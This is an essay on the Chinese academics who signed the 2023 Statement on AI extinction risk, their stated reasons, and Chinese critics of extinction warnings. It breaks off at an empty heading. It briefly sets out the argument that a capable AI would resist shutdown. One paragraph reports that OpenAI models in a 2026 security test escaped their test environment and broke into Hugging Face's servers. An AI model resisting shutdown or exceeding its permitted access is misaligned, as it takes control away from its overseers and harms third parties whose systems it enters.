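# The Chinese Scientists Who Signed the 2023 Statement on AI Extinction Risk

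## The Statement and the Chinese names on it

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories on the first day.

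A few of the signatories worked at universities and research institutes in mainland China. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions them towards the end of a list of notable supporters, as "AI professors from Chinese universities", without naming them. Sheehan writes in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that for most of the previous five years it was unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the Western worry about extreme risks from AI. The signatures are evidence on that question, but how strong that evidence is depends on exactly what the statement said and who signed it.

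### The vocabulary of the debate

The Statement is about extinction risk (灭绝风险 in Chinese), the risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk (生存风险) also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their future, for example under a regime that nobody can change.

Most people who fear such outcomes are worried about later systems, not the chatbots of 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do most or all of the mental tasks that humans can do, and superintelligence would far exceed humans in nearly every kind of mental work. The usual argument is that such systems could lead to loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop them. A very capable system pursuing a goal would have a reason to resist being switched off or altered, because either would keep it from reaching that goal, and if it is much more capable than its operators,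 it may succeed. Some sceptics doubt that machines would have any drive to preserve themselves, and others think the technology is too immature for the question to matter yet.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so "AI *anquan*" can refer to keeping a powerful system under control, protecting a model from hackers, or keeping politically sensitive material off the internet. Sheehan gives the example of China's first regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations in order to control content. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may therefore not be thinking of anything like extinction. The Statement avoids this ambiguity by using the word "extinction" rather than "safety", so the subject of the Chinese signatures is clear.

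### Why one sentence

On the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page, the organisers gave two reasons for the statement. The first was that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement would make that easier. The second was that it would create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, meaning that each would know the others were worried and know that the others knew it too. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many people expressed such fears in private.

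The Center cut the statement to 22 words and left out policy so that more people would sign it. Two months earlier, another non-profit had published the pause letter, an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems, and few people at the leading laboratories had signed it. Hendrycks wanted a text that people could support even if they disagreed about which risks were real and what to do about them. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer statement (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

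The Center for AI Safety then verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact", according to the press release. People entered their full name, work email address, title and affiliation in a form on the Center's website, and the Center sent a message to that address before adding the name. This makes a forged Chinese signature unlikely, though not impossible. The procedure also suggests that people signed as individuals, since it did not require consent from Tsinghua University or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A professor's signature does not commit the institution listed beside it.

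### Three names, then five

On 31 May 2023 TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories: Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's signatory page from that day matches the count. The Center prints their names in Western order, such as Ya-Qin Zhang. By October 2024 it also listed two more academics from mainland institutions, Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University.

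TechNode's count was correct when it was published. The Center evidently added Zhang Jianyi and Cai afterwards, inserting their names into the existing order. In the copy of 31 May, Zhan Xianyuan comes directly before Anca Dragan of Berkeley; in the later copy, Zhang Jianyi and two others are between them. Cai appears in the later copy between two philosophers, Jonathan Simon and Steve Petersen, who were next to each other in the earlier one. It is less clear when the two men signed, because the Center warned of a delay between signing and appearing on the list. The Center put Cai under "Other Notable Figures" although he is a professor of computer science, so someone who looks only under "AI Scientists" will count four academics instead of five.

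| Signatory | Post, according to the Center | Heading | Displayed on 31 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Professor and Dean, AIR, Tsinghua University | AI Scientists | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and head of its laboratory for brain-inspired AI | AI Scientists | Yes |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant Professor, Tsinghua University | AI Scientists | Yes |
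| Zhang Jianyi | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | AI Scientists | No |
| Cai Hengjin | Professor of Computer Science, Wuhan University | Other Notable Figures | No |

Five is a minimum, because the page shows its names in batches behind a "Show More" button and a less prominent signatory could be further down. On 31 May, the first three were all among the first thirteen names, and Zhan, an assistant professor, was well ahead of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Seniority cannot explain that order, and the Center probably wanted readers to notice that the Statement had support in China.

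### The five academics

Zhang Ya-Qin came to the subject from industry. He spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he ran its Asian research laboratory and chaired its Chinese business, and was president of the search company Baidu from 2014 to 2019, according to *Ya-Qin Zhang*, from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). He founded the institute in 2020, and a 2022 AIR brochure gives its mission as using AI to upgrade industry and advance society. His research began with digital video and moved to AI and intelligent transport, which Tsinghua University's *张亚勤* lists as his current fields. Since 2018 he has also chaired the industry alliance around Apollo, an open platform for self-driving cars, according to the World Economic Forum's *张亚勤*.

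Zeng Yi was the Chinese signatory closest to government policy-making. He works on AI ethics and on brain-inspired AI, which borrows from the structure of the brain. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng* lists an ethics centre that he founded at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a post at Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, and a place in the expert group on AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. When he signed, he was also a member of China's national committee on the governance of new-generation AI, an advisory body that the Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng* places under the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021 that ministry's expert committee issued ethical norms, one of which, Sheehan notes, was to keep AI always under human control.

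The other three were less prominent. Zhan Xianyuan works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, at AIR, the institute Zhang Ya-Qin founded. Two of the three names TechNode counted therefore came from one institute, which makes them weaker evidence of a widely shared opinion than two names from separate places. Zhang Jianyi works at a small college in Beijing that trains information security specialists and belongs to the General Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee. That is an unusual employer for a signatory of an American open letter, but it is not evidence of the Party's view of extinction risk. Cai Hengjin, besides holding a chair in Wuhan, was deputy director of the committee on "mental computation" at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a national learned society.

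### Names that belong elsewhere

Several other signatories have some connection with China, and counts differ depending on whether they are included. Alvin Wang Graylin signed as China president of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company. He is a business executive, not a scientist at a Chinese institution. Brian Tse, whose name was on the page by 31 May, heads Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing AI safety organisation. Qin Hongwei signed as a research director at SenseTime, a Chinese company known for image recognition, and Zhang Hongyi signed as a research scientist at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Center does not list where Qin and Zhang were based. They can reasonably be counted as signatories from Chinese industry, but not as academics.

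Three more signatories taught law or philosophy at universities in Hong Kong. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, also signed, as did Chinese-born scientists with careers in the United States, such as Dawn Song of Berkeley. A generous count could reach a dozen or more, but only five signatories show what scientists inside mainland China's research system were prepared to endorse.

Some of the best-known Chinese voices on the subject are not among the several hundred names that the Center displays. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a Turing Award winner and perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, is missing, as is Xue Lan, a leading scholar of technology policy at the same university. According to Sheehan, both men co-wrote a paper with Hinton and Bengio in October 2023, less than five months after the Statement, that warned of the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". Xue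 later spoke beside Zeng at an event on existential risks from AI that the American senator Bernie Sanders convened, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG. Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun, both of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are also missing (Zhang Hongjiang is easy to confuse with Zhang Hongyi of ByteDance). They and Yao later signed statements of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

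The record does not show whether anyone invited these four to sign, or whether any of them declined. Their absence shows that the list of signatories is a poor measure of concern in China. Someone who judged Chinese scientific opinion by that list in June 2023 would have missed Yao, who probably has more influence there than any of the five who signed.

### What a signature is worth

Anyone who signed the Statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which rules out the view that the risk is pure fantasy. The Statement leaves almost everything else open. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in two can sign it, and so can someone who puts it at one in a thousand and thinks that is still too high. Signatories don't have to say whether the danger is five years away or a hundred, or whether it would come from a system that escapes control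 or from people who misuse one. Signing also doesn't commit them to supporting slower development, regulation or a treaty.

The word "alongside" puts AI in the same class of problem as nuclear war without making the risks equal. The headline of the Center's press release went further and placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories endorsed only the statement itself.

Meyer suspected that the statement's lack of detail attracted the company chiefs because it let them advertise the power of their products without limiting their own options. Readers argued over a similar charge on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the launch-day post *Statement on AI Extinction*. One objected that most signatories were academics with no products to sell, and another replied that professors can also sign and change nothing in practice. Both points apply to the five Chinese signatories.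 A commercial motive explains little of their support, since only Zhang Ya-Qin had strong ties to industry and the other four were academics, but signing did not commit any of them to do anything.

Signatures can also have effects regardless of how firmly the signatories believed what they signed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that senior Chinese figures' participation in international forums and publications, including the Statement, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one ranked below economic growth. That is plausible, but Carnegie groups the Statement with Britain's November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, which a Chinese vice-minister attended, so it is hard to tell how much the one-sentence Statement contributed.

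MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Zeng, one of the five, had also signed the pause letter. Unlike the Statement, that letter asked for a specific action, a six-month pause.

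## What the signatories said about their reasons

On 4 June 2023, five days after the Statement came out, Zeng Yi defended both it and the pause letter in the English edition of Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily. His research centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, keeps the text on its website under the title *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. Zeng was writing for himself. Zhan Xianyuan, Zhang Jianyi and Cai Hengjin may have signed for other reasons, and Zhang Ya-Qin held a noticeably different view of the technology.

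### Zeng Yi's argument

Zeng holds that everyone has a right to know the risks of AI, and that developers have an obligation to ensure their systems do not threaten human survival, or at least to make such a threat as unlikely as they can. He concedes that "perhaps only a minority" have signed, but he expects the majority to join once a minority has stepped forward. This expectation is the closest he comes to explaining why he signed, and it fits the Center for AI Safety's aim of making experts' worries common knowledge.

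Zeng also insists that neither document is "aimed at impeding the development of AI", and that both are meant to find a path to its "steady and healthy development". The Statement doesn't mention development, so someone who wanted to ban AI research could also have signed it. His description fits the pause letter even less, since a six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 does impede development while it lasts. Presumably Zeng means that AI would develop better afterwards.

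Zeng says AI belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war because all three are hard to predict, have a wide impact, concern the interests of all humankind and can kill on a large scale. Few people would deny that the first three apply to AI, but they also apply to a financial crisis, so the comparison depends on lethality, which sceptics dispute. Pandemics have killed many millions of people and nuclear weapons destroyed two cities, whereas Zeng has to argue that AI could cause mass death. He makes one argument about "long-term AI", meaning AGI and superintelligence, and another about the "short-term AI" that already exists.

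Long-term AI might exceed human intelligence by so much that it views people as ants. Zeng reports that "many believe" it would compete with humans for resources and might threaten their survival, but he doesn't explicitly say that he agrees. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes a more personal remark from him in its collection of expert statements. He asked why a superintelligence should treat humans with kindness if humans can't do the same for other forms of life. He concluded that the main obstacle to coexistence "lies in humans, not AI".

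Zeng worries about how a superior mind would regard an inferior one, whereas the usual argument about loss of control doesn't depend on what a system thinks of people. Part of his remedy is for humans to behave better, but he doesn't explain why a superintelligence would take its ethics from human conduct. It might do so if it learned its values from records of what people do, but Zeng doesn't propose this in either the article or the remark.

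Unlike most people who warn of extinction, Zeng considers short-term AI the more pressing danger. The short-term risks he describes do not require AGI. He calls current AI an information-processing tool that seems intelligent but has no real understanding, so it makes mistakes people cannot foresee. It does not know what humans are or what life and death mean, and if one of its operations threatened human survival, people might not notice in time. It could also exploit human weaknesses by aggravating hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding. Zeng also warns of lethal autonomous weapons, deliberate misuse, and synthetic disinformation that erodes trust and spreads worldwide through connected networks.

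### From an error to extinction

Zeng partly explains how such a mistake could end humanity. In his account, the system makes the mistake because it doesn't understand its task, and doesn't correct it because it has no notion of death. He says the harm could spread through global networks.

He assumes the rest, starting from an operation that already threatens human survival without specifying it or explaining who would have put a machine in charge of it. Most software has no notion of death but is harmless because it controls nothing lethal. He writes that people may fail to notice the danger in time, but he doesn't explain why the operators and all their safeguards would fail together, or why the harm would be total. A failure that killed a hundred million people would be one of the worst events in history, but about 99 per cent of humanity would survive it.

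AI can exploit human weaknesses without understanding people. A recommendation algorithm that promotes whatever keeps people watching, for example, can learn to show them content that outrages them without having any idea of what outrage is. But outrage kills people only if other people act on it, so the most likely route to mass death is a war that governments start because AI has misled them or angered their publics. Zeng came close to describing this route six weeks later at the UN Security Council. He opposed using AI to automate negotiations between countries, because it could amplify deception and distrust, and he wanted humans to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. If short-term AI would kill in this way, though, its main danger is that it could cause a nuclear war, and even a nuclear war is far from certain to kill everyone.

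His two arguments are also in tension. He thinks today's AI is dangerous because it understands too little, but that superintelligence would be dangerous because it would be so much more intelligent than people. A system that understood life and death would no longer make the mistakes Zeng fears from today's AI, but it would be closer to the superintelligence he fears. He connects the two arguments in undated slides (Zeng, in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*), where he asks what would happen if an AI that can evolve by itself learned to use human limitations to achieve its goal. In the slides, exploiting human weakness is also a long-term danger, and the AI has its own goal.

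Zeng's short-term argument is a good reason to keep AI away from weapons and a fair reason to fear a catastrophe, but he leaves out the steps needed to conclude that AI could cause extinction. That doesn't make his signature insincere, because signing the Statement didn't require a high estimate of the risk.

Zeng's proposals are more specific than the Statement. He says developers should build and release safety solutions, and everyone from users to governments and the media should know the risks. He wants researchers to apply "extreme and stress testing" to every way AI could threaten humanity's existence. He also wants a Global AI Safety Committee with all countries taking part, though he doesn't say what powers it would have. Global Times ran the article under the headline "Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety", which is stronger than both the title on the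 centre's website and the text, in which Zeng never mentions regulation.

### The pause letter, in Chinese

Zeng had already explained his signature on the pause letter to a Chinese audience. In *对话曾毅* (2023) ("A conversation with Zeng Yi"), which the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao printed on 12 May, he said that generative AI was developing so fast that potential risks could become real ones within weeks. He said companies were all building large models, while few people talked about how to prevent harm. He thought a six-month pause was too short to think the risks through and guard against them, but much better than no preparation. He considered the threat from AI as important as climate change and possibly more urgent.

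Extinction doesn't come up in the interview. When Zeng speaks of 实存风险, which looks very like 生存风险 (existential risk), he means a real risk as opposed to a potential one (潜在风险). The harms he described were social. Fabricated material destroys trust, the boundary between people and machines blurs, and organisations hand responsibilities to tools that cannot bear them. The reporter asked him whether humans could permanently control AI and keep it a mere tool. He replied that there was no choice, then talked about safety frameworks, testing, legislation and the neglected use of AI for biodiversity and climate. Someone whose main fear was superintelligence would probably have raised it in answer to that question.

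Twenty-three days later he was writing about threats to human survival. He may have changed his mind, but more likely he fitted his reasons to the document he was defending. The public argument over the pause letter was about the pace of development, while the Statement was only about extinction. He described current AI as a tool that only seems intelligent in almost the same words both times, so he probably held that view more firmly than any particular account of how humanity might end.

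Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is not on the Statement's list of signatories, but he signed the pause letter, according to the newsletter Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. In a mid-2025 interview, he credited the letter with holding back GPT-5, a claim the newsletter calls implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. He also argued against slowing AI down, saying that one shouldn't blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but build stronger shields. Yet he gave no sign of regretting his support for a pause two years earlier, so even a signature under a concrete demand doesn't reliably show what a scientist wants done.

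### The Security Council briefing

On 18 July 2023 Zeng raised the extinction warning at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. He offered his "personal view", apparently in English (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). He said that near-term and long-term AI both "carry a risk of causing human extinction" because people had not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. He added that nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding a solution might take decades.

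He was blunter than the other speakers who introduced the debate. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, mentioned existential risks in passing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke about misuse and unpredictable behaviour but not extinction, although his company's chief executive had signed the Statement.

Zeng's near-term argument had narrowed since June. In Global Times he had described several routes to disaster, including plain error, but his explanation to the Council of why today's AI could cause extinction relied on human weaknesses alone. He also now proposed a working group of experts to advise the Council, rather than a committee of all countries, arguing that scientists would agree more easily than diplomats. This change was a sensible adjustment to the audience, and it may also show that he cared more about starting some international body than about its exact form.

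Global Times printed the briefing a day later, and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023) reproduces that version. Its wording differs from the UN record in many places. The newspaper version describes the risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind". Both texts contain the warning, so the editors of a Party-owned newspaper evidently considered it acceptable to print.

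MIRI writes that Zeng "expanded upon his views" in an interview in March 2024, and quotes him on superintelligence and ants, but it was probably quoting a new translation of his June 2023 article. The quoted words match the article almost sentence for sentence, and MIRI cites a page on a website where Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, publishes translations of Chinese writing on AI risk. In the 2023 text superintelligence "may view humans as ants", but in MIRI's quotation it "will see" them that way. Anyone who took these for two separate statements would wrongly conclude that Zeng had grown more certain.

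### Zhang Ya-Qin's warnings and his optimism

Zhang Ya-Qin's signature is harder to explain. On 8 June 2023, nine days after the Statement, he hosted a discussion at his institute with two other signatories, David Krueger of Cambridge and Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the pause letter. Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023) mentions that the three had signed, "emphasizing the importance of not overlooking potential risks while focusing on technological advancements." That is close to a reason, but the wording is the institute's, not Zhang's, and is general enough to apply to risks much smaller than extinction.

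The institute's report attributes a list of dangers to the three jointly. Researchers can't explain why AI works as well as it does, so they can't reliably predict what it will do. Unexpected behaviour is tolerable in a chatbot but would be catastrophic in a system that controlled nuclear weapons or biotechnology. Profit-seeking companies develop AI much faster than anyone learns to make it safe. The examples of nuclear weapons and biotechnology fill part of the gap in Zeng's short-term argument by identifying what a machine would have to control before its errors could kill on a large scale. It is unclear how much of the list came from Zhang. The report attributes only an introduction to Tegmark's book and the "3R" principles to him individually. Under those principles, AI should be responsive, resilient and responsible, and researchers should put ethics and values above technology.

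Zhang's most quoted warning comes from a 2023 interview with the magazine Internet Weekly. Wasil and Durgin cite a sentence in which he compares every technology to nuclear technology and says that, if humankind had the choice, it would perhaps be best never to discover uranium and radium. The sentence can be read as saying that people have to live with the discovery and manage it, rather than as regret that AI exists, because Zhang is talking about "every technology" and "if humankind had a choice" implies that it has none. The title Concordia AI gave its translation of the interview, "Embracing AI by Prioritizing Values over Technology", supports that reading. Zhang does not explain in that sentence why he signed the statement or say how likely extinction is.

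Four weeks after the Statement, Zhang spoke at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin, on a panel called "Generative AI: Friend or Foe". According to Tsinghua AIR's *2023夏季达沃斯|张亚勤* (2023), he described ChatGPT as the first software to pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. He saw generative AI as a path to AGI and welcomed the nearly one hundred Chinese generative-AI companies that had appeared in about six months. Zeng took a different view of the technology, telling the Security Council that generative AI is "not truly intelligent". In his slides, he questions Turing's idea that a machine which behaves as intelligently as a human is as intelligent as one.

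Zhang was still both alarmed and enthusiastic about AI in March 2025, when the Chinese-language edition of Global Times interviewed him at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. In *10年后,机器人数量或将超过人类* (2025) ("In ten years, robots may outnumber humans"), he predicts that robots will become about as cheap and common as mobile phones and that people may work only two or three days a week. He defines AGI as AI that surpasses more than 95 per cent of people at more than 95 per cent of tasks, and expects it in 15 to 20 years. He says that from now on people should take the risks of AI as seriously as nuclear weapons.

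The interviewer then asked what the greatest risk in AI's current development was. Zhang named "AI isolation" (AI隔离), in which countries split the technology into separate systems for geopolitical reasons, and said it harms everyone's development. He said technical risks "can all be overcome". Zhang would probably not have ranked extinction below a divided market if he had thought it was the central problem, although the question was about the present, and he could consistently believe both that the danger is enormous and that engineers will deal with it. He seems to have signed as an optimist who wanted the risks managed so that the technology could go ahead.

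### Speaking in public in China

All the remarks above were public, and some opinions are dangerous to express in China. According to Logogram, experienced Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and prominent people sometimes repeat a message on instruction. Where the leadership has not settled on a position, however, experts have considerable freedom within their own field, and what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

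On that account, some parts of Zeng's argument deserve more trust than others. A week after the Security Council meeting, he repeated the safe phrase "healthy development" in a Global Times article, *Weaving a global network of AI governance* (Zeng, 2023). He also used "the community with a shared future for mankind", the official English form of a foreign-policy slogan of Xi Jinping's. He may well believe in both, but a careful author would have used them either way. He could have used this safe language without saying that AI could cause extinction. China's own ambassador spoke separately at the Security Council, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* summarizes his themes as human control, misuse by terrorists and American "technological hegemony", with no mention of extinction. Zeng was therefore probably giving his own opinion. Concordia AI infers that worry about catastrophic risk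 existed "within elite Chinese circles", which is true of at least one adviser but tells us little about the others.

MIRI quotes Xi as calling in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". A Chinese scientist who gives the same warning now may be following official policy, so what Zeng said in 2023 is better evidence of his private views than what he says now.

Foreign readers sometimes suspect that such warnings are meant only for them. Zeng's record gives this suspicion some support, since he spoke of extinction in an English-language newspaper and at the UN, but of social harms in Wenhui Bao. However, the Wenhui Bao interview came before the Statement. In February 2026 he discussed superintelligence with a commentator from People's Daily, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) presents excerpts in which he explains why safety should be the top priority. Logogram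 rejects the suspicion for three other Chinese scientists, including Huang, because they mostly gave their warnings in Chinese, often to exclusively Chinese audiences.

Logogram takes vanity more seriously as a motive. Some experts may talk about AI safety to join a global class of far-sighted scientists, and this is more likely the more recent and less substantial their interest is. Vanity therefore seems a less likely motive for Zeng. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) points out that he had co-written an article on international cooperation in AI ethics in 2020, well before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. Zhang's remarks on risk are more general and so are weaker evidence against this motive, but he had been famous in Chinese technology for decades and had little need of an American open letter to become known.

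## How others in China judged extinction warnings

Few people in China criticised the Statement in print under their own names. Most identifiable critics were responding to the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings or the common comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Their arguments also apply to the Statement, though some apply much better than others.

### The press in the first week

An early Chinese report translated the opening of the Statement as 降低人工智能灭绝的风险. The Chinese has no equivalent of the "from" in "extinction from AI", so it can be read as reducing the risk that AI itself dies out. Readers can't have been confused for long, because the report then explained that AI might cause human extinction. It also said that experts wanted AI treated as a risk equal (同等) to pandemics and nuclear war. This is a more serious distortion, because the original word was "alongside".

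The report highlighted three heads of American and British companies, along with Hinton and Bengio. It reproduced the list of signatories in English, including Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng and Xianyuan Zhan, but did not mention that any of them worked in China.

On 3 June 2023 Fortune China published a translation of an American article by Bove (2023), with the English original below it. Bove mentions no Chinese signatory and quotes no Chinese expert. In the original, China comes up only when Hinton explains why he didn't sign the pause letter: "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't." The translator rendered Bove's "existential risks" as 灭绝风险 (extinction risk), which removed the distinction between the two terms.

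The Chinese signatories' names were easier to find in English. TechNode had reported them on 31 May, and Zeng's article appeared in the English edition of the Global Times. Someone who read only the few Chinese-language reports described here could easily have thought the Statement was entirely Western, though other Chinese-language newspapers may have named the Chinese signatories.

### The charge of alarmism

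Chinese has two stock phrases for the charge of alarmism. 危言耸听 means frightening people with exaggerated talk, and 杞人忧天 refers to a man of the ancient state of Qi who worried that the sky would fall. It is hard to find a named Chinese scientist who used either phrase about the Statement. Chinese outlets tended to quote foreigners instead.

Six days after the Statement came out, CGTN, the state broadcaster's English-language channel, ran *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). It quoted Gary Marcus, an American AI researcher, who was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now" because the scenarios were "not that concrete". He did worry that people were building systems they couldn't control very well.

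Marcus was still the sceptic three years later in *AI末日论* ("AI doomsday"), where Zhang Jiaxin (2026) asked in Science and Technology Daily whether the danger was real or a "narrative trap". All the experts in the article work in Europe or North America. Zhang uses 杞人忧天 (groundless fear) only to write that for some AI researchers the worry is by no means that. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”?* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, attributes the view that such fears are exaggerated to Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

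The nearest Chinese equivalent comes from Yang Jianlei, one of three scholars contributing to *人工智能越强,我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?") in the Party periodical Hongqi Wengao. Yang describes both panic about "machines replacing humans" and blind faith in algorithms as a fog that could lead to strategic misjudgement. He wasn't responding to the Statement, and since he goes on to discuss human labour and the status of human beings, he probably had jobs in mind at least as much as survival.

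### Tools without intelligence

On 12 May 2023, eighteen days before the Statement, Wenhui Bao printed a long article beside its interview with Zeng, prompted by the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. Liang Zheng, deputy dean of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, compared intelligence to a sphere, and said that the Go-playing program AlphaGo covered a pinpoint of it, while large language models covered the surface but were still far from the core. Zhang Weiqiang, who headed AI governance research at RealAI, a security company that grew out of Tsinghua, said that when a model produces nonsense, the cause is a technical defect, not self-awareness.

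Liang was fairly relaxed about the consequences. He thought people would adapt to AI as they had to cars, which had brakes before they sold in large numbers and were still getting new safety features, such as airbags, a century later. He admitted, though, that this time the technology was moving "too fast".

Zeng agreed that today's AI has no real understanding, but thought this lack made it more dangerous. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China and chief scientist at Zhang Weiqiang's own company, RealAI, had made a similar point in 2022. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control" while their intelligence is still rudimentary (Logogram's translation). He was thinking of unreliable neural networks and deepfakes, not extinction, and RealAI sells protection against such failures. Still,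 his argument implies that AI can be unsafe even when it is crude.

An incident in July 2026 was stronger evidence against this view. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws, without giving them direct internet access. As Zhong Yan recounts, the models broke out of the test environment, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got into its servers. Zhong Yan concludes that AI can do this without malice if it has a goal and enough tools. The breach affected Hugging Face whether or not the models understood anything in Liang's sense.

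Liang's comparison with cars has another weakness. Airbags came after decades of accidents that engineers could study, whereas an accident that caused extinction would leave nobody to study it. His argument works well for failures that people survive, which may be nearly all of them, but it doesn't show that people will survive every failure.

### Present harms

Bove reports that some experts thought it counterproductive to discuss future extinction while misinformation and bias were already doing damage, and that others suspected company chiefs of using the subject as a distraction. Zhang Jiaxin writes that manipulated information, biased algorithms, lost jobs and surveillance can be observed now, whereas the complete replacement of humanity is remote and highly uncertain. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, adds that describing AI as the technology that decides humanity's fate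 may redirect funding and policy.

There is little sign in China of the crowding out that Luccioni described, and if anything, extinction risk was the neglected subject there. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, compared Chinese and foreign safety tests. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT found that foreign tests tended to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mostly checked whether models complied with domestic laws, policies and values.

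The objection also assumes that people have to choose between warning about present harms and warning about extinction, but Zeng did both within a month. One could still argue that extinction is too unlikely, or too far off, to deserve much effort yet. That is a serious argument, but it depends on an estimate of the risk, which pointing to present harms doesn't provide.

### The nuclear comparison

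Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), scholars of international affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, object to comparing AI to nuclear weapons at all. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Overcoming the trap of the nuclear analogy"), they argue that the comparison misleads people about how AI spreads, what its dangers are and how to control it.

Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and depends on scarce materials such as uranium and plutonium. AI relies far more on open-source work and becomes useful by spreading, so they think it more closely resembles solar power. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they don't know where it is. With AI, regulators and developers share a "common ignorance" (共同无知), since nobody can predict what the risks will be or how they will be distributed. They think strict central control, which suits nuclear technology, would hold AI back and miss its real dangers.

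Su and Jia also say the analogy feels convincing because nuclear weapons and AI both stand out from the other technologies of their time, though this similarity reveals little about how either works. People who accept the comparison then treat China and the United States as if they were the Cold War superpowers of 1962. Public fear makes it harder for leaders to back down, so it can push them towards a more aggressive foreign policy and an arms race. Su and Jia want experts to calm the public, choose less frightening analogies, and stop discussion from centring on superintelligence or doomsday.

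Su and Jia criticize Bengio, Henry Kissinger, Graham Allison and the UN Secretary-General, who all wanted to borrow from nuclear controls to govern AI. The Statement doesn't propose this, and it compares AI to pandemics as well as nuclear war. A pathogen spreads by itself, nobody knows where the next one will appear, and a small laboratory can work on it. Su and Jia recommend biotechnology as a better analogy than nuclear weapons, so their criticism doesn't apply to the Statement's comparison with pandemics.

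"Common ignorance" is also a strange reason for calm, because people who can't tell what the risks are can't tell that they are small. Su and Jia say that the analogy exaggerates the risks, but they offer no estimate of their own. Their warning about fear is stronger, because it would hold even if the danger were real. A government that believes AI is as decisive as the atomic bomb may well conclude that it must get AI first.

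Other Chinese scholars readily use nuclear imagery. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, builds a scheme for AI safety around the idea of a "Chernobyl accident" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance", 2025). Weng calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundant safeguards. Chernobyl is arguably a better model for loss of control than a nuclear bomb, since nobody there intended any harm.

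### A contest over definitions

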